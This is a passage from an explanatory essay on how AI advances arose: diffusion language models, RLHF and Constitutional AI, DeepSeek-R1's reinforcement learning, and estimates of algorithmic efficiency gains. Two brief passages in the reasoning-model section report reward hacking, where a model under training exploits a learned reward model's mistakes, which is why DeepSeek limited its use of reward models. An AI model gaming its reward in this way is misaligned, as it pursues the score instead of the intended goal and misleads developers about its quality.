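where $t$ is the proportion of tokens hidden and $x_t$ is the text with those tokens blanked out. Dividing by $t$ offsets the larger number of blanks when $t$ is high. This is close to BERT's objective of 2018, but BERT always hid about 15% of the text, while LLaDA trains on every proportion up to 100%. It can therefore start from a completely blank answer and fill it in over several passes.

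The idea is also older than BERT. In 2015, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues trained a diffusion model on sequences of zeros and ones, adding noise by randomly flipping them. In 2020, Ho and colleagues pointed out that if the noise hides one item at a time in a fixed order, diffusion becomes ordinary prediction of the next item.

Diffusion language models are attractive for their speed. An ordinary language model needs 100 passes to write 100 tokens, while a diffusion model that fills in five per pass needs 20. But it chooses those five separately, so if both "New York" and "Los Angeles" would fit two blanks, it may write "New Angeles". Using more passes reduces such errors but slows generation.

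*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) reports that Google's text diffusion model generates text up to four times faster. Inception, whose chief executive is the Ermon of Song and Ermon, released Mercury 3 in October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that the model generates 1,068 tokens per second, four to eight times as fast as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, with similar or better quality. Both of those competitors are fast, cheap models, and *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics* (Hiner, 2026) also places Mercury 3 level with the low and middle tiers of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

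Inception's first Mercury model was a transformer, though a company press release calls text diffusion a "fundamentally new approach to large language model architecture". The model differed from next-word models in its training objective and the order in which it generated text. Some developers build diffusion models from models already trained to predict the next word. One example is Nemotron-Labs-TwoTower, which *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) cites.

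### The four tests on diffusion models

By 2020 the main parts of diffusion models were between one and fifteen years old, not counting the physics. Learning to generate data by reversing a diffusion process was a new component in 2015, since no earlier working system had done it. Feller's result and Langevin's equation were old, but neither had been part of a learning system. Under our rule, borrowing from another science can therefore create a new component. This borrowing resembles Brian Arthur's example of the jet engine, in which inventors used a known principle for a new purpose.

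People who see diffusion as recombination can reply that the physics mattered less than the name suggests. *Non Gaussian Denoising Diffusion Models* (2021) replaced normal noise with noise from a gamma distribution, which is skewed, and got better (lower) FID scores on small pictures of faces, in the best case 2.92 against 3.51. Diffusion models for text use no physical kind of noise. The remaining idea is to damage data gradually and learn to repair it, and Vincent's work on denoising had part of that in 2011. Almost everything else in the 2020 system and in Stable Diffusion came from elsewhere in machine learning.

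The case for a new paradigm rests on how image research changed afterwards. Within about two years, researchers largely moved from GANs to diffusion. They took Ho and colleagues' system as an exemplar and worked on questions that hardly arise for a GAN, such as how to schedule the noise and how to generate images in fewer steps. But they still compared FID scores, so the standard of success stayed much the same.

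Diffusion models were both a new paradigm and a recombination, but in different years. The new component appeared in 2015 and changed almost nothing. Practice changed after 2020, because of a system made mostly of known parts. Someone watching only for new components would have predicted the change five years too early, while waiting for practice to change would have given little warning.

Some earlier tools still worked on diffusion models. FID needs only finished images, so it carried over without adjustment. Researchers have also adapted preference training and interpretability methods. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion by generating many pictures and looking for near-copies, much as they had earlier recovered training text from GPT-2.

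Detectors of fake images carried over less well. Ho and colleagues noted in 2020 that images from neural networks had subtle flaws that gave them away, and warned that better generators might make detection harder. At the time, a detector trained on the output of a single GAN could recognise images from many other generators as fake. In 2023 Utkarsh Ojha and colleagues found that this detector classified most images from diffusion models as real. They got much better results by comparing images using features from CLIP, a network not trained to spot fakes.

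## Chatbots trained on human feedback, and reasoning models

Diffusion models and GPT-3 learned to imitate existing pictures and text. This made GPT-3 an awkward assistant, because it might respond to a question with a list of similar questions, which could also plausibly follow it on a web page. OpenAI turned its later models into useful assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reasoning models came from a further use of reinforcement learning, with automatic checks instead of human preferences.

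### How RLHF works

Developers normally start with a pretrained language model and fine-tune it (train it a little further) on good answers that people have written. They then collect comparisons, in which the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt and a person chooses the best. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare short video clips instead of text, and found that people were more consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

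The developers use these choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. They assume that the chance of a person choosing answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Training then minimises the average over all comparisons of

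$$L=-\log\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" Answer A explains how air scatters light and scores 1.5, while answer B attributes the color to reflections from the sea and scores 0.5. The difference is 1, so the reward model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. The slope of the loss is also steeper if they choose B, at 0.73 instead of 0.27, so training moves the scores nearly three times as far after the surprising choice.

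The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The full reward is

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer and $\pi_0$ is the probability under the starting model. The second term is a penalty for drifting. The reward model has learned only from answers of the kind that people compared, so its scores for very different text are unreliable, and without the penalty training can end in strange text that happens to score well.

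If each word of a 50-word answer becomes 15% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 1,000 times more likely. With $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is then $0.1\times\log 1000\approx0.69$, which cuts answer A's reward from 1.5 to 0.81. The penalty slows drift but doesn't prevent it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, give the policy that would earn the most reward if training ran to the end:

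$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With $\beta=0.1$, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7. If it scores 1 more, the ratio grows by a factor of about 22,000.

The usual algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far the model can move in one round. Training maximises

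$$\min\bigl(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\bigr)$$

where $\rho$ is a word's new probability divided by its old one, and the advantage $A$ measures how much better the result was than expected. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, a word that led to a good result gains nothing more once its probability has risen by 20%. PPO needs another network, the value model, to predict the expected reward.

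### Where the parts came from

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the comparison formula in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired contests. The Elo system that rated AlphaGo uses essentially the same formula in different units, so a lead of 200 Elo points corresponds to a difference of about 1.15 in reward.

Learning from human judgements was also established. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained programs on people's ratings in 2009, and Riad Akrour and colleagues learned rewards from comparisons a few years later. Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same basic approach as Akrour's group, which worked on much simpler tasks and used hand-coded features. Ziegler and colleagues credit the drift penalty to 2017 work by Natasha Jaques and others. John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published PPO in July 2017. The paper by Christiano and colleagues had appeared a month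 earlier and used two older, related algorithms.

### From backflips to ChatGPT

Christiano and colleagues worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and their stated motive was safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes the method as a way to avoid writing goals by hand, because a slightly wrong goal can lead to dangerous behaviour. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) introduces it as work by the company's technical AI safety team.

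In their experiments, people watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots learned to walk, run and balance nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. The program never passed the first level of Q*bert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat a standard program trained on the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. The method also worked for goals nobody knew how to write as a formula. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

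The reward model had to keep learning from new comparisons while the program trained. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies.

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights. For continuing a story in a cheerful style, 5,000 choices among four continuations were enough for raters to prefer the new model's text 88% of the time. Summarising went less well, because even after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human ones 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even better. The raters had rewarded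 copying, which the researchers didn't want. Ziegler and colleagues had told them to penalise mistakes but not copying, and suspected that some raters simply checked for copied sentences because this was quick.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, put most of their effort into the quality of the human feedback. They gave raters detailed instructions and regular feedback until the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. They collected 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on these comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. Part of this preference came from the trained models writing longer summaries,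 and correcting for length reduced it by about five percentage points.

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to whatever OpenAI's customers asked for. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who helped to build three sets of data:

- about 13,000 prompts with good answers, for fine-tuning GPT-3
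- 33,000 prompts with between four and nine ranked answers each, for the reward model (nine ranked answers give 36 comparisons)
- 31,000 prompts without answers, for reinforcement learning

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion weights, over GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. When GPT-3 had a carefully written prompt with examples, the figure was 71%. Raters also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the small model because it was better at doing what they asked, not because it knew more. On a test of truthfulness, it did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

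Across all sizes, InstructGPT models invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 when they had to work from a given text (21% of answers compared with 41%). They showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Reinforcement learning made them worse at some standard tasks, such as translating French, but Ouyang and colleagues reduced this damage by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training.

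ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said it trained ChatGPT the same way as InstructGPT, apart from the data. Trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. The starting model came from the newer GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because trainers had preferred longer answers that looked more thorough.

People disagree about how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post by Christiano, one critic called RLHF "really the only substantial difference" between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and blamed it for speeding up a commercial race. Christiano replied that GPT-3.5 was a much better model than GPT-3, and that training it to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

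Ouyang and colleagues' results bear on the second of Christiano's points. In 73% of comparisons, raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to a model of the same size that had only imitated the contractors' answers. On Bradley and Terry's scale that is a lead of about 1.0, while the 85% preference over GPT-3 is a lead of about 1.7. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to account for a little over half of the improvement, and imitation for the rest. That share is larger than Christiano's reply suggests, but the results are for InstructGPT and don't measure how much GPT-3.5 helped.

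### Constitutional AI

Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, and it requires people to read harmful answers. In December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a variant called Constitutional AI, which replaces many of these human judgements with a model's own. Developers write a short list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. The developers then fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.

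In the second stage, a model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train the reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. The only real change to the components was that a model replaced people in making some of the comparisons. Anthropic still used human comparisons to judge helpfulness.

### Reasoning models

In January 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that large language models solve more problems if the examples in the prompt include written reasoning steps, which they called a chain of thought. Later that year Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt often helped even without examples. Writing out the steps gives the model more computation before it answers, and each intermediate result becomes text it can draw on.

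OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, came from reinforcement learning that made its step-by-step reasoning longer and better, but OpenAI kept the details secret. DeepSeek published its method for R1 a few months later. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek's pretrained base model and skipped fine-tuning on human examples. DeepSeek used a fixed prompt that instructed the model to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

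The reward had two parts, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. A program checked mathematics answers against known solutions and ran the model's code on test cases. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because, over long training, the model being trained tends to exploit their mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking.

DeepSeek also dropped PPO's value model. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples 16 answers to each question and compares each reward with the rest of the group:

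$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\ldots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a correct answer counts for more when it is rare. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question.

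The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. If the model solves a problem one time in 50, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 28% of the time. With a success rate of one in 10,000, that falls to 0.16%.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult competition for school students, its accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The January 2025 preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives the final figure as 71.0%, which is still a very large gain. Both versions of the paper report 86.7% when the model answers each problem many times and only its most common answer is scored.

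But R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because it mixed English and Chinese in its working and was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in several stages, which Guo and colleagues tested separately. The last column gives scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which another AI model compares answers to general requests.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
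|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
| R1, first stage | Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| R1, second stage | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| R1, third stage | Fine-tuning on selected answers, including general writing | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1, finished | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks and reward models | 79.8% | 87.6% |

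In the second stage, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model's reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. The third stage used about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated.

In the final stage, DeepSeek returned to RLHF in a form close to Constitutional AI. According to a revised version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), an earlier DeepSeek model judged pairs of answers to produce 66,000 comparisons for training a helpfulness reward model, and a second reward model learned to tell safe answers from unsafe ones. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer led to reward hacking.

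### Were reasoning models a new paradigm?

People who see reasoning models as a new paradigm can point to how they improved. Earlier language models learned mainly by imitation, so they were limited by the quality of human examples. Guo and colleagues argue that R1-Zero could find strategies outside those examples. The change resembles the step from AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero. Reasoning models also made it routine to use more computation when answering a question to get a better answer.

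Other researchers quickly followed R1's example. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the AI researcher Huan Sun called the model "quite influential" and suggested that it might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for language models in 2025 up to that point.

The opposing case is that DeepSeek used known methods. Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* argues that the mechanisms behind AlexNet, transformers, RLHF and reasoning models all existed by the 1990s, and that each advance came from learning at scale from a new source of data, such as human judgements for RLHF and automatic checks for reasoning models. The essay dates RLHF to the 2022 InstructGPT paper, five years after even the modern version appeared, and its claim about the 1990s holds only if we describe the mechanisms in very general terms.

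The essay's claim about data can also support either answer. We have counted a kind of data as a component, so an advance that used a new source of data would be more than a recombination. But automatic checks weren't new in 2025. In 2022 Hung Le and colleagues at Salesforce used test cases to reward a language model that wrote code. In the same year Eric Zelikman and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the model on it. Their method already combined a pretrained model, a chain of thought and an automatic check, though on a much smaller scale and without GRPO.

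Much of the reasoning models' ability also came from the base model. DeepSeek notes that its pretraining data contained a lot of worked reasoning, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported that base models given hundreds of attempts at each problem solved at least as many problems as versions trained with reinforcement learning. This suggested that the training mostly made existing abilities more reliable. A month later, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that longer training on more varied tasks did produce solutions that the base model never reached. The two results are compatible if short training mainly selects among strategies the base model already has and longer training builds on them.

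Reasoning models look like a recombination that became a new paradigm for language model research. They had no clearly new component, but developers reorganised their work around them.

### The four tests on chatbots and reasoning models

When ChatGPT was released, the parts of RLHF were between two years old (GPT-3) and seventy years old, and Ziegler and colleagues had combined almost all of them in 2019. InstructGPT was new in its range of tasks and the care that went into its human data. R1's parts ranged from policy-gradient methods, which date from 1992, through GRPO, from 2024, to DeepSeek's own base model, which was only weeks old. R1-Zero mainly changed how the parts were connected. Users had previously requested written reasoning in a prompt, but training now shaped it through its effect on the answer, which also made it a possible target for safety monitoring.

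RLHF changed how researchers judged language models as well as how they trained them. They had mostly tested models on public sets of questions with known answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that such tasks made up only about 18% of what their customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. They made human preference their main measure, and it became common to rank chatbots by which answers people liked. Reasoning models partly reversed this change, because developers again focused mostly on problems with checkable answers.

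Error on unseen answers, an old measurement, proved a poor guide to InstructGPT's quality, much as prediction accuracy had for AlphaGo Zero. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the contractors' answers, this error began to rise after one pass through the data. Engineers normally stop training at that point, but Ouyang's team trained for 16 passes because people's ratings kept improving.

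Tests of reasoning models needed adjusting too. A score now means little unless it is reported with how much working the model could write and how many attempts it had. Examples in the prompt had greatly raised GPT-3's scores, but they consistently made R1 do worse, so DeepSeek advises users to leave them out. A tester who still included them would have underestimated R1.

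## How much of the progress came from ideas, computing power and data

We can't work out how much each part of a system contributed just from knowing how old it is. GPT-3 had almost no new parts, but OpenAI trained it with far more text and computing power than GPT-2. To compare the contributions of ideas, computing power and data, researchers need a common unit, and they usually choose computation.

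The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the number of times less computation it needs to match an old method's performance:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{C_{\text{old}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough example. Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1. DeepSeek used 2.788 million, about one-eleventh as many, to train V3, which performed about as well or better. The two companies used different chips and different data, so their methods don't account for the whole difference.

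The gain also depends on how we measure performance. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-weight InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which took more than 100 times as much computation to train. RLHF therefore had a gain of over 100 when measured by human preference, but less than 1 when measured by French translation, which it made worse.

### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed published results for 231 language models. (The first author is Anson Ho, not the Jonathan Ho of the diffusion papers.) They knew each model's size, the amount of text it had learned from, and how well it predicted standard test passages. They then fitted a formula for the prediction error:

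$$L=\frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

Here $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of weights and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the amount of training text, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. The growth of these factors measures progress in methods. This measure includes every improvement that the number of weights and the amount of text can't explain, so cleaner training text also counts as progress in methods.

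By this estimate, the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. From 2014 to 2023, that comes to a roughly 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Later work often gives the period for this gain as 2012 to 2023, but halving every eight months for eleven years would give a gain of about 93,000-fold. Computing budgets grew about a million-fold between 2014 and 2023. Anson Ho and colleagues attributed 60–95% of the reduction in prediction error to greater scale and 5–40% to better methods.

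They were cautious about the 22,000, since no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000. Anson Ho has since become more doubtful. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho explains that the formula wrongly assumes all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. According to a critique by Parker Whitfill, correcting this could lower the yearly rate of progress by up to a factor of nine. Other estimates with similar halving times are weaker support than they seem. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three of them and points out that two, of eight and six months, are for the cost of training a model, while the third, of seven and a half months, is for the cost of running one.

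People also quote two figures from the 2024 paper for the transformer's own gain, about 7 and about 60. The paper's estimate is 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The other figure, 61, is an example it cites from earlier work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who compared a 2017 transformer with a 2014 recurrent network at translating English into French. Using 61 instead of 7.2 raises the transformer's share of a 22,000-fold improvement from about 20% to about 41% on a logarithmic scale.

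Sanderson and colleagues used the translation results of Vaswani and colleagues to estimate the transformer's gain at a factor of 20 to 50. But both figures compare a single transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks, which takes several times as much computation to train as one network. Google's single recurrent system took about seven times as much computation to train as the standard transformer and still scored lower on German, so the transformer's gain over that system was at least sevenfold.

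### Testing the parts separately

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million weights, changed one part at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
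|---|---|---|
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotated queries and keys | Wave patterns to mark word positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU units | GELU units | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the learning rate | Older schedules | under 1.05 |

These gains don't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four older parts at once, to approximate a transformer of 2017, the modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the older one, whereas multiplying the separate results would have given 3.55. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work much worse than it did in a Model T. Parts developed together suit each other, so swapping one at a time overstates each one's importance.

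They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Switching from the LSTM to the transformer gave a gain of 7.9 times at this small scale, less than the 21.7 times found by multiplying the gains from the separate changes. Multiplying 7.9 by estimates from other studies for mixture of experts (2), better data (3) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6) gave a total of about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000.

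### An advantage that grows with scale

To explain the shortfall, Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes on the same web text. The error of each followed a power law:

$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and 1.9 is roughly the lowest error that any model could reach, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much computation therefore cut the transformer's avoidable error by about 19% and the LSTM's by about 14%. If we set the two errors equal and solve for the ratio of computation, we get

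$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C_{\text{transformer}}}\;\propto\;C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.093/0.067-1}\approx C_{\text{transformer}}^{\,0.39}$$

so every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation widens the gap by a factor of about 2.4. The measured gap was 7.9 at a total error of 5.3 and 29 at an error of 4.4. Extended to the computing budgets of 2017, it comes to about 77. There is no single number for what the transformer was worth, which is one reason the published figures disagree.

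Developers also learned to use their computing budgets better. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in computation for larger models. Their rule was to use ten times as much computation to train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that model size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, and demonstrated this with a model called Chinchilla. At large budgets, the older rule becomes less efficient relative to the newer one as computation increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the lost efficiency from the formulas, assuming that developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

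For the typical computing budget of a notable model in 2023, about $1.3\times10^{22}$ operations, they extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 times. Because gains multiply, each change's share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The transformer's share is $\ln 352/\ln 3360=5.86/8.12\approx0.72$.

| Change | Gain at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
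| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and refinements since 2017 | 2.6 | 12% |

This gives some support to the view that progress depends on rare breaks. The transformer, a new component under our rule, accounts for most of the total, and the many refinements since 2017 account for little. But the transformer was worth 352 only because budgets had grown so much, so its 72% doesn't separate the contribution of ideas from that of computing power.

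Gundlach and colleagues point out that measured progress in algorithms can depend on which model is used as the baseline. Suppose a company trains the same kind of mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a larger budget. Its efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but it remains twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Someone who used only the LSTM comparison would report rapid algorithmic progress, even though the company had only increased its budget.

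The total is very uncertain. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the final runs took three days on eight GPUs. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs in the study's first version used less than $10^{17}$ operations, so the budgets of 2023 were over 100,000 times larger. If the difference between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the total would be 485 or 35,860. In the first version, the total was above 20,000 for a somewhat larger budget, which seemed to match the earlier estimate well. The revised total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and about 28 times smaller than the 93,000 that the same rate of halving would give over eleven years.

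The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for the 2018 recurrent translation program that beat the large transformer. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale seems more reliable than the figure of 352, because it appeared within the range of the experiments and an earlier study found the same for speech.

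### Computing power and hardware

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives computing power most of the credit. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that AI researchers keep building their own knowledge into their systems. This helps at first, but then progress stalls, and a more general method that can use more computation wins. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In the 1970s, statistical methods beat speech recognizers built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go and computer vision, and says that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve indefinitely with more computation.

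AlphaGo Zero is the strongest example for this view, since the program became much stronger after DeepMind removed human games from its training. But AlphaGo Master, which still used human games, had already achieved about three quarters of that improvement. RLHF fits the view less well because it adds human judgements.

*The Bitter Lesson* argues that the ideas that win are those that make good use of more computation, so ideas still matter. The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues report measure how well a method does this. The lesson leaves out how much general methods can differ in this respect. An LSTM is a general method that learns from data and has little human knowledge of language built in, yet its predictions improved less with extra computation than the transformer's did, so someone still had to find the architecture that scaled better.

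Sara Hooker, then at Google, emphasises the kind of hardware more than the amount. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she says an idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is the long delay before deep learning succeeded. Most of its parts existed by 1989, but ordinary processors suit neural networks badly because they work through instructions more or less in sequence and waste time moving data to and from memory. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

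Software had a similar effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to know LISP or Prolog, languages that suited hand-written logical rules but made neural networks awkward to program. Hooker suspects the problem continues. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolutional networks, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips designed for the usual networks. A new chip cost $30–80 million and took two or three years to develop, so companies had little reason to build one for an unproven idea.

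If Hooker is right, major advances used old parts partly because good ideas weren't practical until suitable hardware existed. That would explain AlexNet well, but diffusion models less well, since hardware doesn't seem to have been their main obstacle.

Gundlach and colleagues found that their LSTM did worse than the transformer with the same number of arithmetic operations, so the transformer's success wasn't only a matter of suiting the chips. The transformer also kept GPUs busy by dropping recurrence, so its advantage in money or time was probably larger than they measured. Hooker concedes that it is hard to judge whether an idea won because it suited the hardware, since nobody can rerun history with different chips.

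### New data and better data

In a 2025 essay reprinted by Freethink, the researcher Jack Morris credits each major advance to a new source of data, such as ImageNet for AlexNet and the text of the web for transformers. He suggests that the methods mattered less. Without transformers, he writes, we might have settled for LSTMs or state-space models, a newer relative of recurrent networks. He mentions a team that spent about a year adjusting a state-space model until it roughly matched a transformer trained on the same data.

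AlexNet needed the ImageNet photographs, but its lead in 2012 came from its method. Teams had already competed on ImageNet photographs for two years, and the 2012 runner-up made many more errors than AlexNet with the same photographs.

The transformer first succeeded on standard translation data that its rivals had also used. Training on web text came later, and in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments the LSTM needed up to 29 times as much computation as the transformer to learn from the same web text. That counts against LSTMs as a substitute, but not against state-space models. Some other architecture could probably have learned from the web, but the choice of architecture still mattered.

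Morris's account fits RLHF and reasoning models better, because their training depended on human comparisons and automatic checks. But other researchers had used both kinds of data on a smaller scale years earlier. Morris's claim is only about the first use "at scale", which makes it hard to refute, because any earlier use can count as too small. His list also covers only the advances that led to language models. Outside that line of work, diffusion models overtook GANs using the same image datasets, and AlphaGo Zero outperformed earlier versions with one fewer source of data.

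Patel and Han (2026) make a more careful case for data in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At $10^{19}$ operations, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a gain of 12.0, while replacing GPT-2's recipe with that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, gave 3.7.

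Here too the gains don't multiply. Together the two changes improved efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold gain from multiplying 12.0 by 3.7. The comparison also starts from GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the change that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Patel and Han add that careful selection of text may help small models more than large ones, and that newer recipes may have been valuable mainly for making huge training runs possible, by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory.

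Their result doesn't support Morris's version of the argument, because most of the later collections are selections from the same crawl of the web. The 2019 collection contained pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. For the 2025 collection, developers trained a classifier to predict which pages would improve a model. So the gain came mostly from better selection from data people already had, which is an improvement in method.

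Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, also attributes most of the progress to better data, and treats recent work on reinforcement learning as a partial exception. He thinks better data helped there too, because language models had become good enough to earn some reward from the start of training. DeepSeek's training method for R1 also depends on starting with a model that can earn some reward.

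Another way to save computation is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance for about 3% of the training computation. The saving is more than 30-fold only if we leave out the computation used to train BERT.

### Counting recombinations in research papers

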